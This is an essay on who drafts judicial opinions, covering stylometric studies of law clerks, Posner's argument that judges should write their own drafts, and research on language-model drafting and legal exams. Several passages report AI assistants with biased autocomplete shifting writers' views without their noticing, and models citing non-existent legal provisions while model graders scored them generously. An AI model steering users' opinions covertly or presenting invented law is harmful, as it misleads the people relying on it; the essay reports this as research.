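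Judge Easterbrook's opinions allowed a cleaner test. He writes his own opinions but lets each clerk, usually two a year, draft one, typically near the end of the clerkship. In *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (2012), Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon collected his opinions from 1984 to 2010 and tried to identify the clerks' drafts. Easterbrook told them which they were only after they had guessed.

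The researchers first tested their method on a problem they could check. They added one "Imposter", an opinion by another judge on the same court, to each year's set of Easterbrook's opinions. They then ranked the opinions in each set by how much they differed from the rest, combining four measures: function words, punctuation, the 100 most common words, and words that Easterbrook seldom used. Guessing would place the Imposter at the 50th percentile on average. The method placed it at the 26th, and ranked it first in eight of 26 years.

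The clerks' opinions were much harder to find. They ranked at about the 45th percentile on average, only slightly better than guessing, and the result was statistically significant only at the lenient 90 percent level. To check whether they had trained the method on the wrong material, Bodwin and colleagues retrained it on the clerk-drafted opinions from even-numbered years and tested it on those from odd-numbered years. The average rank improved from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance.

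Bodwin and colleagues conclude that the clerks had learned to write like Easterbrook, helped by his supervision and editing. The study can't separate the clerks' imitation from the judge's rewriting because only the finished opinions were available. A drafter who has spent most of a year in chambers and whose work the judge edits closely leaves almost no trace in the style. Most judges delegate more drafts and probably edit them less, so their clerks may be easier to detect, but researchers can't test this because no other judge has told them which opinions clerks drafted, as Easterbrook did.

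### Style across whole courts

In 2005, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati used compression software to measure how consistently 98 federal appeals judges wrote. The software stores repeated strings of letters only once, so a judge's opinions should shrink more when compressed together if their phrasing is similar. Choi and Gulati expected Posner, Easterbrook and Michael Boudin, all reputed to write their own opinions, to be unusually consistent by this measure, but they weren't. Cruder measures, such as how often judges cited their own earlier opinions, matched the reputations better, though Rosenthal and Yoon point out that clerks may be just as keen to cite their judge.

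Carlson and colleagues used function words to study Supreme Court opinions from 1792 to 2008. They looked for two possible effects of yearly clerk turnover. A justice's style should shift more from year to year because part of the writing team changes, and the justices should come to sound more like one another within a year if young lawyers with similar training write alike.

Carlson and colleagues found that the range of writing styles within a single year narrowed over the Court's history, and that justices who had more clerks wrote less consistently across their careers. The link between clerks and consistency held after they accounted for how much each justice had written and for the passage of time.

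The dates fit the clerk explanation less well. Carlson and colleagues estimated from the data that the trend in the Court's spread of styles changed direction in 1926. That was a year or so after Congress gave the Court much wider power to choose its cases, and clerks were still mostly doing research. In their fullest model, the number of clerks predicts a justice's consistency only up to about 1940, before clerk drafting became routine. They say they can't fully separate the effect of clerks from other changes over the same decades.

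### Clerk experience and timid prose

Posner and others have argued that young clerks write nervous opinions that are too long and have too many citations. Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc make a similar claim in their 2019 paper on who writes World Trade Organization rulings. They say junior staff think they must analyse every point the parties raise, and that they add long background passages and views on questions nobody needs to settle.

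If inexperience is the cause, the effect should fade as drafters gain experience. US Supreme Court clerks leave too soon to show whether it does, so Mascini and Holvast tested the idea in the Netherlands, where many clerks stay on. They analysed 4,642 of the administrative court judgments published in 2020, the work of several hundred judges and 519 clerks. They predicted that experienced clerks would write shorter judgments, with fewer legal references and less standard wording.

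The researchers counted a clerk's experience from the first published judgment that named the clerk. To measure standard wording, they used software that turns each judgment into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and then compared each judgment with the same clerk's other judgments. They also accounted for the judge's experience, the level of court, and whether one judge or a panel decided the case.

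The results, in standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra experience, were:

| Feature of the judgment | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | Less | 0.16 less |
| References to cases and statutes | Fewer | 0.09 fewer |
| Length | Shorter | 0.12 longer |

All three are small, and the drop in references is negligible in absolute terms. Mascini and Holvast give the increase in length as about 53 words for every 100 days of experience. But they measured length in characters, and some of their other figures, such as a gap of 7,905 "words" between panel and single-judge cases, seem plausible only as characters. The increase is therefore probably about 53 characters, or eight words.

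The researchers suspect that experienced clerks write longer judgments because they get harder cases, but Dutch courts formally assign most cases at random, so that may not be the reason. Differences in caseload could also explain the wording result. The software responds to subject matter as well as style, so a senior clerk with a more varied caseload would look less standardized without writing any differently. The published judgments covered only 5.9 percent of the cases the courts handled that year, and routine cases were underrepresented.

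These findings weaken the claim that delegation itself makes prose timid. Dutch clerks draft most of these judgments, and their habits change somewhat with experience. But Mascini and Holvast had no judgments written by judges for comparison, so they can't show that an experienced clerk writes as boldly as a judge would. Their result also complicates the American studies, because if one clerk's judgments become less alike as the clerk gains confidence, variety in a judge's opinions doesn't always mean that more people wrote them.

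### Looking for a machine's style

None of these studies looked for text by a language model, and V would be a poor way to detect it. A judge who replaced four changing clerks with one model might get a lower score, closer to Holmes's. A judge who used the model for half the opinions and clerks for the rest might get a higher one. Because using a model could move V in either direction, a change in V would not be evidence that a judge had used one.

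Comparing new opinions with a judge's older ones is more promising, but it has the same problem that Easterbrook's clerks posed. The drafting tool that Los Angeles judges are testing draws on samples of the judge's own work, so it is meant to sound like the judge from the start. A court could use Bodwin and colleagues' design to check whether the comparison still works, by hiding AI drafts, edited in the usual way, among a judge's own opinions and seeing whether the tests rank them as outliers.

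False positives are the larger difficulty. One of the four tests in the Easterbrook study flagged opinions with too many of the words Easterbrook seldom used. It correctly flagged 8 of the 26 Imposters and wrongly flagged 63 of his 1,630 opinions. Its error rate on his opinions was just under 4 percent, yet 63 of its 71 flags were wrong. If a detector of the same quality scanned 1,000 opinions, 20 of them drafted by AI, it would flag about 6 of the AI drafts and about 38 of the others. A detector built for AI text could do much better than this test, but as long as AI drafts are rare, even a good one will produce many false accusations.

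Estimating the share of AI drafts across a whole court is easier, because nobody has to decide about any single opinion. If a detector's error rates are known, the estimate is:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

With the Easterbrook figures, a court where the detector flagged 5 percent of opinions would have an estimated AI share of about 4 percent. If the false positive rate were actually 4.5 percent instead of 3.9, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent, and at 5 percent it would be zero. A researcher can measure the false positive rate on opinions from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since almost no judge could have used an AI drafting tool then.

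That rate may not hold for later years, because judicial style drifts. Carlson and colleagues found that justices write more like their contemporaries than like distant predecessors. Bodwin and colleagues found that the main pattern in appeals court opinions' use of common words tracked the year rather than the judge and accounted for 22 percent of the variation. The pattern that separated Easterbrook from his colleagues accounted for 9 percent. A detector trained on human opinions from 2020 could flag opinions from 2026 partly because they are newer.

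A correct detection can mislead too, because judges borrow text. Ian Sulam ran plagiarism software on Supreme Court opinions in an unpublished 2014 study, which Carlson and colleagues describe. About 6.6 percent of the text matched the parties' briefs and 7.2 percent matched the lower court's opinion. If a lawyer used a model to write the brief, the judge may copy the model's sentences into the opinion. A detector that flagged them would be correct, even if nobody in the judge's chambers had used a model.

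## What a judge loses by editing instead of writing

Richard Posner thought judges did serious harm by editing their clerks' drafts instead of writing opinions themselves. As chief judge of the Seventh Circuit from 1993 to 2000, he advised newly appointed judges to write their own, even if the early ones were hard going, and to use their clerks for research and criticism. The harm isn't obvious when a clerk's draft reaches the result the judge chose and sounds much like the judge, and the judge corrects it before signing. Clerks for Frank Easterbrook, Posner's colleague on the court, learned to write so much like him that statisticians could barely pick out their drafts.

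Posner (2013), in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, gives several reasons for this advice, and a judge could accept some of them and reject others:

- Writing is a process of discovery, so an editor misses ideas that a writer would have had.
- Whoever writes the first draft controls the final text more than the editor realises.
- A clerk who already knows the result will be tempted to hide a flaw in the argument instead of reporting it.
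- An opinion in someone else's words isn't an authentic account of how the judge met the case.

### Decisions that "won't write"

American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they have voted for a result and then can't produce a convincing explanation of it. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) collects their accounts. Judge Alvin Rubin wrote in 1981 that most judges had at some point read the briefs, studied the record, decided to affirm or reverse, and then found that no professionally acceptable opinion would support that result.

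Suppose a panel votes to dismiss an appeal as late. In discussion, "it came in after the deadline" sounds like a complete reason. The judge who writes the opinion has to say when the deadline began to run, and may find that the statute counts from the day the party received the ruling, a date that nobody established. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote his own first drafts partly because writing tested his reasoning in this way. "I don't really understand a case until I write it out," he said, as quoted in Howe's *What's the Problem with SCOTUS Clerks? (Redux)*.

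Oldfather explains the effect using the work of psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia. Some writers mostly put down what they already know, while more practised writers go back and forth between what they want to say and how to say it, and their thinking changes as they do. Such a writer might try to define a key term for readers, discover that the idea behind it was never clear, and have to rethink the whole point. Oldfather thinks this will change a judge's rationale more often than it changes who wins, but the rationale is what binds later courts.

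Experiments give this account partial support. People were better at solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, when they talked through their reasoning. In three experiments by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, people who wrote out their reasoning were less swayed by how a problem was worded. But putting thoughts into words also made some judgments worse. People who described a face in words were worse at recognising it afterwards. In a study by Sieck and other colleagues, people who had to justify in writing whether two stories were analogous paid more attention to surface similarities and less to the underlying structure.

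That last result is awkward for lawyers, because arguing from precedent largely consists of deciding whether two stories are alike. But Oldfather calls the research exceptionally thin, and most of it concerns speech rather than writing. He expects writing to help with logical questions of law, make no difference in easy cases, and sometimes hurt when a decision rests on complex facts that are hard to put into words.

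Posner himself says that in a difficult appeal a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. If so, the writing test catches results that no good argument supports, but it can't help a judge choose between two defensible results, which is where judges have the most freedom.

Oldfather calls it an "open question" whether editing can do the same job as writing. He suspects that it can't, because if writing improves the analysis and a clerk does the writing, it is the clerk's understanding that benefits. Judges who edit describe a substitute for writing. Lat reports that Beverly Martin of the Eleventh Circuit goes through a draft with the clerk who wrote it, asking questions. If she doesn't understand something, the clerk teaches her until she does, often over several meetings, and in between she rereads cases and parts of the record. This could expose a bad argument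 about as well as writing would, because the judge has to follow each step and the clerk has to defend it. Martin adds that she doesn't do this every time, and that she discusses a draft less if it has the right result and reads clearly.

Judges usually delegate drafting to save time. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said she would have liked to write all her own opinions but didn't have time. Posner calculated that, at four hours for each first draft, writing them herself would have taken 60 hours a year, or 3 percent of a 2,000-hour working year, based on her 75 opinions over five terms. She would also have saved some of the time she spent editing.

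A judge on a busy appeals court can't write every first draft. Each judge on Martin's court takes part in 723 merits decisions a year, and one judge's share of the opinions is about 240. At Posner's rate, the first drafts would take 960 hours, nearly half the working year, without counting motions and petitions for rehearing. But if one opinion in ten sets a precedent, roughly the share across the federal appeals courts, a judge could write those 24 in 96 hours. A judge who took three times as long as Posner would need about 290 hours, or one working hour in seven. The caseload is therefore a good reason to delegate most opinions but a weaker reason to delegate all of them. Some editor judges already divide their effort this way. Judge Diane Sykes says her precedential opinions end up 60 to 75 percent her own writing, while she edits routine ones lightly.

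Lat also thinks it inefficient to choose people for their skill as managers and then require them to become writers. Of the federal appeals judges in office in 2014, only 6.7 percent came to the bench straight from teaching law, the one common legal career that consists largely of writing. Most had been judges on other courts or had practised law, and were used to supervising other people's drafts. Posner answers that judges would improve with practice and after some years would write better than any clerk who stays for one year.

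Judge Kermit Lipez defends clerk drafting because it allows fuller explanations, which he thinks make judges more accountable and the law more predictable. If he is right, a judge who writes everything may understand the case better but explain it less fully to the parties.

Posner's point about discovery is stronger when a language model writes the draft. A clerk who drafts an opinion still has to find the words, and can tell the judge if the opinion won't write. When a model drafts, nobody does that work. A model can also produce a fluent page in support of almost any result, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that a draft exists. Lipez's defence is somewhat weaker too, because a long, heavily documented opinion used to be a sign that someone had spent days in the record, and a court can now have one in minutes.

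*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and less mental engagement than people who wrote unaided. Weaker connectivity isn't the same as misunderstanding, and a judge who has read the briefs and heard argument brings far more knowledge to the text than a volunteer given an essay topic. No experiment cited here compares judges who write with judges who edit, the comparison that would settle Oldfather's question.

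### The drafter who already knows the answer

Posner worries that clerks who draft opinions may hide flaws in the reasoning. After the judges have heard argument and voted, a clerk who is drafting the opinion may notice a problem that the bench memo should have raised. Telling the judge means admitting the oversight. The clerk is also likely to see the job as writing a brief for the side that won, so hiding the problem may feel like part of the assignment. Lat quotes a similar point from Gulati and Posner's interview study, that few clerks are bold enough to tell a judge that the arguments for the chosen result aren't good enough.

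Alex Kozinski, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, disagreed, saying that any decent clerk will argue when the judge's reasons are unconvincing. Posner replied that clerks are young, inexperienced and conscious of rank, and that some judges, including Kozinski, fire clerks.

Surveys give some support to each of them. *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?* (Holvast and Mascini 2020) reports a study of 81 judges on state high courts, most of whom said a clerk had at some point changed their mind about an outcome. They estimated that this happened in 10 percent of cases on average. So clerks do speak up, but Posner is talking about what happens after the vote. The Dutch judges in Holvast and Mascini's own survey said it was exceptional for a clerk to get a decision changed at that stage. That could mean that clerks rarely find a serious problem after the vote, or that they find one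 and keep quiet.

Posner concedes that judges have the same weakness. Most are former advocates, and a judge who writes alone may also produce a brief for the result. The only advantage of having the judge write is that a judge who runs into trouble while drafting can change the vote, or at least ask the panel to reconsider. A clerk in the same position would first need the courage to disappoint an employer.

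A model has no earlier advice to cover up and no job to protect, so the embarrassment in Posner's story disappears, but the assignment problem gets worse. A judge who asks a model for an opinion affirming the lower court will get one. Ho and Martin's experiment, in which a model reasoned smoothly from a misstated precedent, suggests that the opinion may come without any warning of problems. A clerk who spends two weeks on an opinion has time to develop doubts about it.

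Judges can recover some of the warning they lose by not writing. They can have the model draft the opposite result, list the best objections to their own result, or answer the legal question in a fresh session without being told how they voted. Few judges could ask a clerk to write every opinion twice, but a model can do it. If the draft for the losing side is plainly better, the judge has reason to reconsider the vote. If the two are equally persuasive, the first draft's persuasiveness was no evidence that the vote was right.

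The judge can also swap the roles by writing first and asking the model to criticise the draft. Lat points out that when judges write their own drafts, clerks are reluctant to criticise their boss's work. Posner had his clerks call him by his first name to make it easier. Rank isn't an obstacle for a model, though it may agree too readily for other reasons.

### How far a first draft steers the signer

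Posner's claim about control is hard to test by asking judges, because he says the editor doesn't notice the loss of control. Lat's reply relies on judges who edit heavily. Kozinski and his clerks might take a single opinion through fifty drafts, and Scalia revised his clerks' work until it was unmistakably his. Sam Bagenstos, a former Ginsburg clerk whose comment Howe reproduces, says Ginsburg told him her ideas before he started, often in a long memo or outline, and kept his words only where he had captured those ideas. Sometimes he came in to find that she had drafted a section overnight.

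Under instructions like Ginsburg's, the judge outlines the opinion before the clerk drafts it, so the judge's thinking shapes the draft rather than the other way around. Heavy editing protects less against the drafter's influence, because an editor can replace every sentence and still not think of a precedent the drafter left out.

*Wie neemt daadwerkelijk de beslissingen binnen de rechtbanken?* ("Who really makes the decisions in the courts?"; Holvast, 2017) offers the closest look at how this works day to day. It describes eight months of fieldwork in two Dutch courts, where Holvast followed 137 cases from the first reading of the file to the judgment, sat in on deliberations, and interviewed more than 80 judges and clerks.

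In administrative cases, Dutch clerks often draft the judgment before the hearing to help the judge prepare. One experienced clerk said that, out of deference, he crossed out the heading "judgment" and wrote "instruction" above it. After the hearing he adjusted the text a little, and nine times out of ten it could be issued much as he had prepared it. In Holvast and Mascini's survey, most judges said they adopted a clerk's entire draft unchanged in no more than a fifth of cases. Both accounts can be true, because a draft with a few small edits no longer counts as unchanged.

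Holvast also found that the layout of a document can steer judges. In the criminal division of one court, the clerks' preparation form had a place for each piece of evidence of guilt but no dedicated place for evidence of innocence. All the judges she interviewed said they never prepared for a hearing from the clerk's document alone, but she observed two cases in which a judge evidently had. A drafter's influence isn't necessarily harmful, though. Several judges valued the documents as protection against tunnel vision, because the clerk might have spotted something they had missed.

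Holvast and Mascini then ran an experiment to measure how a clerk's memo influences judges. Dutch administrative judges all read the same facts about a mayor who had ordered a mother and her three children out of their home after drugs turned up there. Some judges also received a clerk's memo stressing points in the family's favour, others received one stressing points in the mayor's favour, and the rest received no memo. Neither memo recommended a result outright. The judges then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to suspend the eviction.

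| What the judge read with the facts | Average rating | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Memo favouring the family | 7.0 | 6.1–7.9 |
| No memo | 5.3 | 4.2–6.4 |
| Memo favouring the mayor | 5.0 | 4.1–6.0 |

Which version a judge read accounted for about a sixth of the variation in the ratings. The memo for the family moved judges' ratings by 1.7 points, and the memo for the mayor made no detectable difference. The analysis included only 63 judges, so it could easily have missed an effect of a point or more. About 27 percent of the judges approached took part, and the case was urgent and had a thin file, conditions in which a memo probably matters most. Still, these were working judges who knew the survey was about clerks' influence.

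The experiment concerns a memo that judges read before deciding. Holvast and Mascini note that nobody had tested whether drafting the judgment itself changes who wins. If judges do settle the result before they see a draft, a slanted draft is more likely to affect the grounds than the outcome.

Researchers have looked for clerks' influence in the votes of US Supreme Court justices. Conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks, so the two will agree whether or not the clerks persuade anyone. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by using the timing of hiring. Justices choose clerks a year or two ahead, so the clerks who arrive in a given term reflect the justice's earlier views. If a justice's votes then shift with the politics of the new clerks, beyond the justice's own long-run drift, the clerks are a likely cause. The researchers estimated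 clerks' politics from records of political donations, which over 70 percent of the clerks had made.

They estimate that a justice would cast about 4 percent more conservative votes in a term with that justice's most conservative set of clerks than in a term with the most liberal. The effect was larger where more was at stake:

| Type of case | Increase in conservative votes |
|---|---|
| All cases | 4% |
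| Closely divided | 12% |
| High-profile | 17% |
| Legally significant | 22% |

This pattern fits Posner's claim about unnoticed control poorly. If clerks moved votes by slanting work that the justice didn't check, the effect should be strongest in dull cases, where the justice pays least attention. Bonica and colleagues think it more likely that clerks argue openly for a result in cases both sides care about, and sometimes win. They present this evidence as only suggestive. Data on votes also can't show how the grounds or wording were chosen, and a drafter has the most discretion over those.

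A model is less likely than a clerk to influence a judge in the way Bonica and colleagues describe, because it doesn't spend a year talking with the judge and arguing for its views. But judges can invite that kind of influence. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, told the ABA Journal that she treats AI as a "thought partner" and finds it useful to evaluate its suggestions, even though some are junk.

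Clerks' leanings vary from chambers to chambers, and some justices have sought out variety. Scalia often hired a liberal "counter-clerk." Judges who share one model lose that variety, but they can discard its drafts more freely. A judge may hesitate to throw out weeks of a clerk's work, but can ask a model for one or more new drafts that rest on different grounds.

Experiments with AI writing assistants come closer to Posner's claim that the editor doesn't notice. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, some with an assistant that completed their sentences with a bias toward one side. In a survey afterwards,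 the views of those who had used the assistant had moved toward its position, and most didn't realise the suggestions were biased. Warning people, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

To study how this happens, Bhat and colleagues replayed writing sessions to 19 people, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant, built to take a side on whether social media is good for society, offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Writers stopped searching for their own ideas and began judging the ones on the screen. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit.

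Judges know far more about their cases than these participants knew about social media, and nobody has shown that commercial legal tools push toward one side, as these assistants were designed to do. But the participants' feeling of control matters here because judges who edit drafts cite the same feeling as assurance. Lipez says he has no reservations about calling the opinions he produces with clerks his own, since he decided the case, gave the first directions and spent hours rewriting. He may well be right about his own opinions, but the participants in Bhat and colleagues' study were just as confident that they were in control and, according to the logs, were mistaken.

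Digital Watch also reports that the biased suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, apparently because people had in effect written the biased view themselves. A judge who writes an opinion with an assistant finishing the sentences is closer to the people whose views moved most, while a judge who receives a complete draft is closer to someone reading a ready-made argument. Posner's advice to write the first draft therefore protects a judge only if the judge turns the suggestions off.

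### Whose opinion it is

Posner thinks that an authentic opinion "discloses the judge in the act of judging," and that a judge can't do that in another person's words. In a book that Lat quotes, he adds that justices who don't write their opinions may not understand them very well, or may soon forget them, and will then have trouble seeing how they bear on the next case. This seems plausible, and the risk would be greater for a judge with 240 opinions a year than for a justice with 15. But the evidence is mostly Posner's experience, and Martin's sessions with her clerks are meant to prevent this problem.

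An opinion isn't necessarily better because the judge wrote it. When Posner clerked at the Supreme Court, Justice William O. Douglas wrote his own opinions, and Posner thought they were the weakest on the Court because Douglas was bored. A clerk turned out to have written some of the Justice William Brennan opinions that impressed Posner. Judge James Wynn asks why it should matter how an opinion came about if it is good. An appeals court opinion also has to win the agreement of other judges, who may ask for changes, so it is never one person's unfiltered account.

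A model's prose may also misrepresent the person who signs it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others judge the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. With AI help, writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions when told of them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text. Other readers found AI writing more persuasive the more it distorted.

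Something similar could happen to a judge who found a case close and gets back a draft that sounds certain. The judge may notice the difference and keep the draft anyway because it reads better. Posner complains at length that clerks overstate too. But he thought the remedy was for judges to write candidly, and a judge who prefers the more confident version has no reason to do that.

William Domnarski, a lawyer who writes about judges, has a simpler objection that applies whatever the text is like. In *The Taciturn Judge* (2007), he says that judges who don't write their own opinions are "betraying their craft." Five years later he wrote that judges can't legitimately put their names on opinions they didn't write, though he allowed that doing so wasn't quite plagiarism. He liked to quote Judge Henry Friendly, who said he wrote his own opinions because "they pay me to do that." A related complaint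 is that delegation gives power to law clerks, whom the president doesn't nominate and the Senate doesn't confirm. Members of Congress suggested in 1958 and 1973 that Supreme Court clerks should face confirmation hearings.

Domnarski's claim is about what a judge's job is, so no experiment can refute it. His opponents see the job differently. Lat, for example, sees the judge as a chief executive. Howe asks why a justice should differ from a president, a legislator or a senior law partner, who all sign things that others wrote. Janet Alexander, a law professor whom Howe quotes, says that judges organise their work as the best law firms do, and that they can do the judging while clerks write the first drafts. But the wording of a precedential opinion is law, whereas a partner's brief only has to persuade a court and a president's speech isn't law. On that view, drafting such an opinion is part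 of the decision, and a court can treat it as staff work only to the extent that the judge has also settled the wording.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, applies the defence to machines in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (2026). She is answering Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appellate justice who asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs in his own style and was dismayed to find them "not bad." She argues that every objection to AI in the courthouse applies equally to clerks and staff attorneys, whose drafts judges review, revise and sign while remaining the decision-makers. She adds, incorrectly, that nobody has ever called this an abdication of judicial authority. Lat quotes the phrase "a scandalous abdication of judicial responsibility", which goes back to a 2005 article about Justice Harry Blackmun's clerks.

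McCormack's argument is strong against Domnarski, because anyone who accepts a judge's signature on a clerk's text has already given up the principle that judges must write what they sign. It is weaker against Posner, whose claims depend on what the drafter does. A clerk works through the case, can be questioned about it afterwards, and may object. A judge who relies on the clerk for those things loses them when a model replaces the clerk, even if the judge reviews and signs as before. McCormack is concerned with judges who have no clerk and whose motions have waited more than a year, and those judges lose much less by using a model.

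Judge Scott Schlegel of the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal told the ABA Journal that the public expects, as part of the "social contract," a human being to be "struggling through the difficulties of a case" and making the decision. He uses AI to search records and summarise testimony, and does not object to judges using it to proofread or edit their draft opinions. A judge who writes a draft before asking a model to tidy it has plainly done the struggling, but one who votes and then asks a model for the opinion has done it only if the hard thinking came before the vote. Judges who have found themselves unable to write an opinion supporting their vote know that they can wrongly believe they have finished that thinking.

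## How good the reasons written by a model are

The reasons in a model's draft can misstate the law or the record, or state both correctly and still fail to support the outcome. They can also support the outcome well without having influenced it, and then a losing party who appeals will attack considerations that didn't decide the case. Most tests of language models check for errors of law and fact, or only whether the model picked the right winner.

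### Getting the law and the record right

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and people who want to join it have to write a judgment in a two-hour exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) report having three language models sit the exam under the same time limits, with no corrections to the output. The official committee gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to Bielik, a small Polish model. The pass mark was 50. All three got zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, although they could search a database of commentary and past rulings and the human candidates could not.

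The models cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions and got the size of the panel wrong. GPT-4.1 built its ruling around a legal problem that the case didn't raise. Yet it scored 18 out of 20 for the construction of the judgment, and at first the texts seemed valid even to the committee. But GPT-4.1 extracted facts accurately. In a separate test on 101 cases, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had sent the other side a copy of the appeal, with nearly 99 percent accuracy.

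The team then had GPT-4o mark the same three judgments using the committee's criteria and the correct analysis. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 each for legal provisions. Many larger tests also use models as graders because human marking is slow and expensive, and their scores should be read with some caution.

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on the written exams that Brazil uses to select judges, including 16 exercises that ask for a complete judgment. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 6.97 out of 10, and GPT-4.1 averaged 5.20. Complete judgments were harder than essay questions. Four models marked the answers. As a check, another model wrote answers using the marking scheme, and the markers gave those nearly full marks. This shows that the markers recognise a good answer, but not that they give low marks to bad ones, which the Polish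 grader failed to do. They were at least much stricter than the Polish grader, since no model reached 7.

In a small test, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason to a ruling. Three senior law students compared the results with the Court's reasoning in 22 cases. Without guidance on method, GPT-5.4 went through nearly all the steps that the Court's approach requires, and the students rated its thoroughness at 3.95 out of 5. The rating rose to 4.45 when the prompt included an expert's description of the steps. Raina and colleagues still call the analyses complete in structure but shallow, a harsher judgment than the students' ratings.

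This looks far better than the Polish result, but the task was easier. The facts came from the Court's own judgments, already sorted and summarised, and the researchers supplied a list of the precedents the Court had cited.

The best model now scores nearly 89 percent on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, according to Ho and Martin. In a blind comparison, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors about 75 percent of the time. They rated 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40 percent of one colleague's. For a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer's chambers compiled a 43-page appendix of federal officials whom the president can remove only for cause. A Stanford research tool repeated the search in under an hour and found 93 percent of the entries, plus at least eight plausible ones missing from the appendix.

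Judges may not get reasons this good, because they are more likely to use the AI inside legal databases than the leading general-purpose models. When Ho and Martin asked a Westlaw tool to compare several states' open-meeting laws, it analysed Pennsylvania's law on municipal pension funding instead.

Companies have released stronger models since these exams, so the scores probably understate what a court could use now. Rerunning the Polish exam with a current model and the same human examiners would help, because the zero for legal provisions is the most worrying result for a signer.

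### Following the law to a result

Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested whether AI models decide cases as judges do. They reran with AI an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to act as an appeals judge at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a military leader who had supported forces that committed atrocities. Judges read different versions of the case, in which he either showed remorse or ridiculed the tribunal, and the precedent they received supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

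In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions and compared its decisions with those of the judges and 91 law students. This table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, with percentages calculated from the published differences between groups.

| Defendant and precedent | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
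| Unsympathetic, precedent for upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic, precedent for reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant and showed no sign of following precedent. The students and GPT-4o responded to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy. But the table shows that when the precedent pointed to reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in about three quarters of its runs. This supports a weaker claim than Posner's in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, where he says of the AI, "It simply followed the law." Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward upholding, since appeals courts uphold most of the rulings they review. Upholding wasn't strictly an error, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding.

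"Judge AI" doesn't conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. The model's rulings resembled those of students, and few people think students make better judges. The paper suggests that experienced judges may depart from a rule because it gives a bad result, which legal scholars call realism, while students and models stick to the formal law, which is called formalism. But the experiment can't show that the judges had good grounds for departing from the law. It had only 31 judges, spread over four versions of the case, and they upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent pointed the other way, which neither realism nor formalism explains.

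Newer models follow the law more closely, at least in an easier case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident while a friend is driving, and the court sets damages for pain and similar harm at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so the judge has to choose which state's law applies. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. In some versions the law gave the judges discretion, so not every departure was a mistake. Older models that answer without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

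Most cases that reach an appeals court are less clear than this one, and in a hard case the parties' arguments should matter. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much they do. They took 15 appeals from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups then decided the cases. For each pair of advocates, the score is:

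Persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

Each advocate appears on a random side, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each would win about half the time and the score would be 0. If one advocate won 75 trials out of 100, the score would be 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won roughly 58 to 70 percent of the time. The best advocate beat the worst 63 percent of the time with the least persuadable model and over 90 percent of the time with the most persuadable.

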